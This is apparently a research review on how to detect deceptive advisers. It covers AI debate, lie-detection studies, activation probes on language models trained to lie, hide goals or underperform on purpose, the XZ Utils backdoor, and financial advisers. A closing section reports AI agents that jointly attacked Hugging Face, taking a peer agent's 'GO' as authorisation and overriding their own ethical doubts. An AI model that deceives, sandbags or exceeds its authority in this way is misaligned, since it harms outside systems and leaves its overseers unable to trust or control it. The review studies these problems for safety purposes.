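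In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges difficult questions about a text they could not read. Experts could read the text and show the judges short quotations from it. In consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Judges were correct 74 per cent of the time in consultancy and 84 per cent of the time when two human experts debated.

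The 74 per cent is an average over honest and dishonest experts. If judges sided with honest experts 90 per cent of the time, for example, they rejected dishonest ones only 58 per cent of the time. The human experts were more skilled than the AI experts, and they made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. About half of the errors in human consultancies occurred because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to reveal.

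*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human experts with language models. Human judges were 88 per cent accurate after reading a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were 76 and 48 per cent accurate, respectively.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used only language models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and programming. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but the results of this comparison were mixed when the judge could see the same material.

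Later work uses questions on which people already have strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19 with help from one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 per cent overall, but helped people with mainstream views considerably more than sceptics.

Debate has an important advantage over DISARM because the judge doesn't need to know which adviser is lying or what tactics it is using. But debate needs an opponent who knows the facts and tries to expose the lie, and the experimenters always supplied one. Outside the experiments, a person who consults a second adviser has no such guarantee, because the same party may be paying both advisers.

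## Tests of lie detection, from text to model internals

Someone with only one adviser can't compare accounts, so they have to recognise a deceptive message directly. Being able to do this would help most against a deceiver who gives honest advice until the one message that matters, because the earlier advice reveals little about that message.

### People judging strangers

People are poor at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths, which reflects a tendency to believe what they heard.

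When such a judge calls a statement a lie, the odds of deception rise by a factor of only 1.2 (the likelihood ratio, 0.47/0.39). Greater suspicion doesn't seem to help, since in studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to reject more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

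Individual talent and experience made little difference either. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by the same researchers found that the best individual score, about 75 per cent, was no higher than luck alone could have produced. Experienced judges did no better than novices. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) describes two possible reasons. People may rely on the wrong cues, which training could correct, or lies may leave few cues to find, in which case training would not help.

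The judges in the pooled studies did not know the speakers, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds. An advisee usually knows more about her partner and the task, and can ask questions. But she may trust her partner more than she would trust a stranger.

### Lies between allies

The board game Diplomacy is closer to a working partnership. Seven players each control a European country and compete for territory. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once, so a player can promise support and attack instead.

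In 2020, Denis Peskov and co-authors published twelve games in which the players had marked their own lies. Only 842 of the 17,289 messages, about 5 per cent, contained a lie. Their best classifier, which used the earlier conversation and the balance of power, predicted lies nearly as well as the players did, but that is a low standard. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier of this kind caught only 17 per cent of lies.

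Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to do better by calculating what would happen if a player accepted a proposal. They used CICERO, a Diplomacy program from the technology company Meta, which can estimate how well each player will do after any set of moves. Suppose Germany asks France to move an army away from their border and promises to support it elsewhere. The method calculates three quantities:

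bait = France's prospects if it agrees and Germany keeps its word − France's prospects if it sticks to its own plan and Germany still does as promised

switch = France's prospects if it agrees and Germany keeps its word − France's prospects if it agrees and Germany betrays it

edge = Germany's prospects if France agrees and Germany betrays it − Germany's prospects if it makes the same attack but France sticks to its own plan.

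Suppose France's prospects are 10 under its own plan, 13 under an honest deal with Germany and 6 if Germany betrays it. The bait is 3, France's gain from choosing an honest deal over its own plan. The switch is 7, the difference for France between an honest deal and a betrayal. If Germany plans to betray France, and France's agreement would raise Germany's prospects from 9 to 14, then Germany's gain, the edge, is 5. A trained classifier then combines these quantities with the wording of the message.

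Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, of which 80 were lies. For comparison, they gave a small language model the message, the state of the board and CICERO's prediction of the sender's moves.

| Method | Lies caught (of 80) | Honest messages flagged (of 920) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | About 44 | 412 |
| Checking the proposal's consequences | 19 | 1 |

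A player can therefore take the second method's warnings seriously, but learns little when there is no warning. A message that passes still has a 6 per cent chance of being a lie, compared with 8 per cent before the check. Of the 61 lies the method missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal to evaluate.

In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. The three quantities measure how tempting a betrayal would be, so false alarms can occur when a player resists the temptation.

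The method also requires a program that can estimate the consequences of each choice. In Diplomacy, both players can see the board, and only their intentions are hidden. The traveller in the hills has no map, so he couldn't calculate how much following the guide's advice would harm him.

### Reading a model's activations

An AI adviser provides evidence that a human one does not. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

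score = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*).

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best separate examples labelled honest from those labelled deceptive. In one common method, the examples are factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. Researchers then set a threshold so that the probe flags only, say, 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

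In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors reported that such a probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

They also trained 13 models to lie about themselves. One treated its user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it correctly labels as honest. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

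| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 85 | 52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81 | 65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85 | 50 |

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues obtained much better results, partly on the same kinds of trained liars. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts and trained more complex probes, some of which read several layers and many words at once. Some transcripts came from a text version of Among Us that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built in 2025 for studying deception. Most players in the game work together on tasks, while a few impostors secretly eliminate them and then have to avoid suspicion in group discussions (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

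Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest message. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect detector gives 100 per cent. The researchers asked eight models with hidden goals whether they had one, and the probe scored between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent on five of them. The two probes in Cooney and colleagues' tests had a median of 75 per cent on models trained to lie.

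In one test, two models, only one of which had a hidden goal, gave the same denial of having one. With their reasoning removed, the text did not show which model was lying, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent.

A simpler method did about as well as the probe on the eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The method's median AUROC was 91.3 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for the probe. A model that answers "yes" after a lie may still give "no" a higher probability than it would after an honest reply.

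Probes had a clearer advantage when models carried out hidden tasks alongside their assigned work. On the largest Qwen model, with false alarms at 1 per cent, the best probe outperformed a strong language model that read only the agent's actions. The probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after a hidden task began.

All of these methods require access to the model's internals. The company running an adviser has that access, but its customers usually don't. Probes could therefore help a company whose model misleads people against the company's wishes, but they don't protect customers from a company that wants to mislead them.

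### Where a model commits to deceive

A probe typically scores a statement the model has already made. Merrill and Srivastava instead looked for the point in a model's reasoning where deception became likely. They used five settings, including the maze guide from the start of this report and an investment adviser paid by commission. One of the adviser's products pays the highest commission but has the lowest expected return and the highest risk, so they count recommending it as deceptive.

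Merrill and Srivastava cut the model's written reasoning off after a particular sentence, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it ended in deception. Repeating this at other sentences shows how the probability of deception changes. Suppose the model recommends the bad product in 15 of 50 continuations when the cut comes after sentence 20, and in 40 of 50 when it comes after sentence 21, which mentions that this product pays best. The estimated probability of deception has risen from 30 to 80 per cent. If a single sentence raises it by more than 30 percentage points, they call this a commitment juncture.

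Between 16 and 58 per cent of deceptive reasoning traces contained a point of no return, depending on the model. On average, it came 57 to 67 per cent of the way through. For three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no such point. In traces without one, deception may have become likely gradually or been likely from the start.

They then tested whether a classifier could recognise these points in a setting it was not trained on. Classifiers that used only the words had an AUROC of at most 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. Those that combined activations with information about which earlier words the model was attending to reached 70 to 76 per cent. The words used to deceive thus differed greatly between a card game and a car sale, but some of the internal changes were similar.

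To test whether these internal changes help cause deception, Merrill and Srivastava copied activity from an honest continuation into a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it draws on. This made the deceptive sentence 31 to 77 per cent less likely in settings other than the one used to choose the heads. A related intervention during normal writing, tested on one model, reduced deception less, from 63 to 52 per cent.

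### Uncertain labels and assigned roles

A detector's measured accuracy depends on which examples researchers label as deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers have too few examples they can label with confidence. They discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It may have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe something false.

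Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. This makes labelling easier, for example when a model misreports a result that appears earlier in the same conversation. But it leaves out true statements that mislead, such as the guide's remark that the path to the inn is wider and drier.

As a partial solution, Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and testing the answers. The guide could describe the path truthfully, but if the traveller asked whether it led to the town, the guide would have to lie, admit the truth or evade the question.

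Establishing what a model believes is also difficult. Cooney and colleagues checked whether their models used the hidden belief in unfamiliar tasks. The better version of the model with a secret about the user's gender did so in 78 per cent of cases. They acknowledge that this check is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that researchers can detect in some way.

A probe may also respond to the subject of a conversation or to a role the model is playing. In one example from Smith and colleagues, the prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent covering up a security breach. The model assured the president that all was well, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. A probe trained on such replies might learn to recognise fiction rather than deception. A model playing an impostor in Among Us raises the same problem,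 because the game requires it to lie.

The two identical denials best answer this objection, because their subject and wording were the same. But another result from Hollinsworth and colleagues shows that roles still affect the probe's results. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, to behave normally with customers on a free plan, and to deny having any such goal. With the threshold set for 2 per cent false alarms, the probe flagged 94 per cent of false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of denials to free customers.

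They suggest that the model, in its role with free customers, may in a sense not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe worked correctly, but an inspector who tested the model as a free customer would still have found nothing wrong.

They explain another failure in a similar way. On a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the probe's AUROC was only 63 per cent, but rose to 93 per cent when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They conclude that the model had probably not been aware of its goal. If so, a low probe score can reflect either an honest model or one that doesn't know what it will do.

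It is also unclear how well any of these detectors would work on a model that had learned to evade them. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, and they consider doing so an important next step.

A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence, but it may be incomplete. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a language model that read the trained liars' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent, far better than the probes, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Smith and colleagues point out that using written reasoning to label responses means that any deception the model doesn't write down is labelled honest.

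Merrill and Srivastava's method depends less on the model being candid, because it measures how each sentence changes what the model does next. However, it can't pinpoint a decision that isn't reflected in what the model writes.

### False alarms when lies are rare

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of an adviser's messages are deceptive, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are deceptive and the detector catches 95. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest messages. The probability that an alarm is correct is therefore

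95 / (95 + 99) = 49 per cent.

A detector with a high AUROC can do even worse. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9 per cent. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases when the threshold allowed 2 per cent false alarms, but only 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent. The table applies these and other detection rates from this section to the same 10,000 messages.

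| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example above | 95 | 99 | 49 per cent |
| 2025 probe, after Cooney and colleagues' correction | 73 | 99 | 43 per cent |
| *AgentDecept* probe, looser threshold | 57 | 198 | 22 per cent |
| *AgentDecept* probe, stricter threshold | 19 | 99 | 16 per cent |
| Checking proposals in Diplomacy | 24 | 11 | 69 per cent |
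| Person judging a stranger | 47 | 3,861 | 1 per cent |

The results in the table come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked against each other. The Diplomacy figure is also very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. For the *AgentDecept* probe, the stricter threshold halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the correct ones, so an alarm is less likely to be correct.

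After an alarm, a 49 per cent probability of deception is too low to justify dismissing the adviser, but high enough to justify checking the message before acting on it. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability would rise to about 99 per cent. But two probes trained on the same examples are unlikely to be independent, so a better second check might be to send someone to look at the bridge.

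If the detector doesn't flag the advice, the probability of deception falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. But this assumes that the detector catches 95 per cent of the kind of lie the adviser is telling. A probe trained on instructed lies may be much worse at catching a model that has been trained to lie, as happened in Cooney and colleagues' tests.

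## Cases outside the laboratory

Experimenters know which advisers are lying because they assign the roles. Outside the laboratory, deceptive advisers are usually identified only if someone catches them, and investigators must infer their aims from what they did. Known cases can show that a tactic works in practice, but they rarely show how often people use it.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. From October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes and gradually became his co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

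A proposed change to a program is a kind of advice, because the maintainer has to decide whether to accept it. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed how Jia Tan gained the right to make changes without the maintainer's approval.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a change from Jia Tan for the first time |
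| April to June 2022 | Two other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a new version for the first time |
| 23 and 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and publishes a version containing it |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes a second version with a revised backdoor |
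| 28 and 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund reports the backdoor privately, then publicly |

Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, was trying to make his own computer run faster, not reviewing Jia Tan's work, when he noticed that one program was using more processing power than it should. He warned the public 34 days after the first malicious version appeared. TechTarget quotes him as saying that Linux distributors had not yet widely adopted the two malicious versions, and had mostly put them in pre-release systems.

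Jia Tan's earlier contributions gave no warning because they were good. Many of them look fine "even in retrospect", as Cox puts it. An honest contributor would have sent much the same changes, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and two years of such changes were only weak evidence of honesty. Jia Tan behaved much like the enemy in Sobel's model, who earns trust in order to exploit it later.

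The project had even started with small stakes, as Kreps recommends. Collin reviewed Jia Tan's first changes himself, and Jia Tan could add code without approval only later (The Intercept, 2024). But two years of routine programming took little effort compared with the value of secret access to computers around the world, so the attacker had good reason to wait.

Checking where the malicious version came from would not have helped either. Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security company Socket, told Duo that the attacker was the person "legitimately authorized to publish this".

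The other accounts were a better clue. In June 2022, Collin explained that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was a hobby. Someone using one of the accounts, "Dennis Ens", replied that the community wanted more and suggested that he hand over the maintainer's role. Many of the email addresses never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in data breaches, and Cox thinks somebody probably invented them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

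Collin seemed to be hearing from several independent users, but they may all have been one attacker. He could have looked into these people without examining any code, though many genuine users also have little public history.

Some of Jia Tan's preparations look suspicious only in hindsight. In March 2023, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that tests free software automatically, which is normal for a maintainer. Three months later, an account called "Hans Jansen" contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. Cox grants that this change could have been innocent by itself. But the account's only other trace online is from March 2024, when it asked the Linux distributor Debian to adopt the second malicious version.

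The betrayal also took more than one false message. When tests of the first malicious version began to show errors, Jia Tan published a fake fix as a distraction. The real fix was a new set of backdoor files, which Jia Tan said would make some test data easier to reproduce. Meanwhile, other developers were about to remove the connection between programs that the attack depended on. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this made the attacker hurry, which would have made mistakes more likely.

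The plan is an inference. If the accounts that pressed Collin were fake, then by the spring of 2022 somebody was trying to gain control of the project. But the first few changes are also consistent with an honest contributor who later became malicious, or with an account that later passed to someone else.

It is even harder to judge how often this happens. Cox describes the attack as apparently the first known serious one of its kind on widely used free software. One known case suggests about one undiscovered case if outsiders discover half of such attacks, and about 19 if they discover one in 20. Nobody knows the discovery rate, and it's not reassuring that Freund found this attack by chance.

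### Advisers who earn commissions

Financial advice is easier to study because researchers can send in pretend clients and count official complaints. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained auditors to visit financial advisers, pose as clients and present different investment portfolios.

The auditors' portfolios were designed to distinguish biased advisers from incompetent ones. Incompetent advisers should make mistakes in all directions, whereas biased advisers should make mistakes that earn them money. Some auditors appeared to be chasing returns, meaning that they bought whatever had recently done well. This habit is bad for clients, but advisers can profit from the extra trading. Others held a lot of stock in one company, a mistake that an adviser would gain by correcting. A third group already had what they needed, a well-diversified portfolio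 of index funds with very low fees.

The advisers' mistakes tended to be profitable for them. They encouraged auditors to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to auditors who started with good, low-cost portfolios. Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisers often reinforce biases that serve the advisers' own interests. Slides by Schoar (2025) describe a later version of the study with more than 450 visits.

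This is good evidence of bias but weaker evidence of lying. An adviser may believe that a skilled manager is worth the fee, and the commission gives him no reason to question that belief. Schoar also asks whether clients' existing beliefs limit what advisers can tell them. An adviser who calls a client's favourite strategy foolish may lose her to one who doesn't.

Clients cannot easily tell which financial advisers are salespeople, which weakens another objection, that many advisers are salespeople and their sales talk should surprise nobody. When the auditors made their first visits, brokers in the United States only had to recommend suitable investments, while registered investment advisers had a stricter duty to act in the client's interest. Members of both groups called themselves financial advisers, and many people belonged to both.

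Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the official records of about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Because a complaint doesn't prove wrongdoing, they counted only six of the 23 categories of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

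About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. The median settlement was $40,000, but a few very large ones raised the average to $550,000. Egan and colleagues report in the 2019 published version of their paper that roughly a third of these advisers were repeat offenders.

A bad record was a useful warning. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm and location. A clean record was much less useful. If 7 per cent of advisers are five times as likely to offend, they account for about

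0.07 × 5 = 35 per cent

of new misconduct. The other 65 per cent comes from the 93 per cent of advisers with clean records, whose risk is therefore 0.65/0.93, or about 70 per cent of the average. A client who avoids every known offender has reduced her risk by less than a third.

Many clients don't avoid financial advisers with records of misconduct. The records are public, but Egan and colleagues suggest that unsophisticated clients may not know they exist or how to read them. Misconduct was more common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with more elderly and less educated people. An adviser in this market can find new clients even if, as theory predicts, those he deceived never trust him again.

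Employers did punish offenders, and about half lost their jobs within a year. But 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within the following year. The firms that hired them tended to employ more offenders already and to be less likely to dismiss people for new offences. At some firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record of offences, compared with about one in 36 at another.

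The two studies measured largely different things. Recommending an expensive fund to someone who already has a cheap one is usually legal, so most of the biased advice the auditors encountered would not appear in the official records. The 7 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how many clients receive biased advice. It also omits illegal conduct that no client noticed, and clients who trusted their adviser most were presumably the least likely to notice.

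### Disclosing a conflict of interest

One remedy is to require advisers to disclose their commissions to clients. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an advisee who knows the adviser's bias is not deceived, but real clients would have to correct for that bias by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discounted biased advice too little, even after the adviser had disclosed a conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers who expected clients to discount their claims had a reason to exaggerate more, and they felt freer to do so once they had given a warning.

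Suppose an adviser estimates that a house is worth 100. If the client doesn't know about his conflict of interest, he says 110, and she takes off 5 and arrives at 105. If he discloses the conflict, he says 125. She trusts him less and takes off 12, but still arrives at 113. Disclosure helps only if it increases the client's discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers with disclosed conflicts of interest again gave much more inflated advice than those with undisclosed conflicts, and the people they advised again failed to discount it enough. The researchers still favoured transparency, as long as it isn't treated as a substitute for removing the conflict.

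An adviser with a reputation to protect might behave better. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied this with advisers who had an incentive to make clients overestimate the value of a jar of coins. They found that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This may also explain why clients in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment were too suspicious, since an adviser who recommended the worse project knew he was doing so. A doctor with ties to a drug company may believe her own advice, and a patient who finds her sincere may see no reason to discount it.

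Disclosure could do more good before the advice begins, because an adviser who knows he will have to announce a commission may decide not to accept it. But an adviser whose whole salary depends on commissions can't easily refuse them.

The same problems would arise with an AI assistant whose owner earned money from some of the products it recommended. Even if a label disclosed that a recommendation was sponsored, customers might not know how much less to trust it. Someone who buys a slightly overpriced fitness tracker is also unlikely to find out that the advice was slanted, let alone complain, so few cases would appear in official complaints.

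An assistant would at least be easier to audit than a person. A researcher could ask it the same question thousands of times and compare how often it recommended a product before and after the seller began to pay. Without such a test, users have little reason to trust a company's promise that payments don't affect the answers, because a company that sold its answers would make the same promise.

### Messages between AI agents in July 2026

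In July 2026, during internal tests at OpenAI, many AI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they were exchanging messages and advising one another.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents' messages led other agents to drop their reservations. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent described this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

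METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical concerns "only rarely materially limited" what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

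Agents also persuaded other agents to act against their own interests. One agent had agreed to an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, then tried to postpone the experiment. Another agent urged it to keep its commitment and argued that the results would "save hundreds". The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

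Sometimes one agent steered another away from harm. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for their consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI also quotes agents that read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

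Robinson and colleagues go further than the evidence when they describe the incident as a few "maliciously-aligned" agents persuading others to pursue damaging goals. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the agent that wrote "GO" was trying to mislead anyone, and it may have had the same goal as its reader. When METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the test would score their work. Only 25 appeared to join because another agent had given them a job or as part of a division of labour.

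So the adviser and the advisee may have had a conflict of interest only with the people who set their tasks, not with each other. An agent in this position needed to check whether its adviser was entitled to give permission, because checking for lies or a hidden aim might have turned up nothing wrong.

The evidence comes from excerpts of an enormous record. METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is based on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. It is also impossible to tell from the transcript whether the hesitant agent would have gone ahead without the "GO". Controlled tests of malicious advice can answer such questions because they run the same task with and without an adviser.

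OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This distrust has to be selective, because agents without authority can also give good advice. The agent that planned to email a stranger dropped the plan after another agent objected, and the objecting agent had no more authority than the one that wrote "GO".
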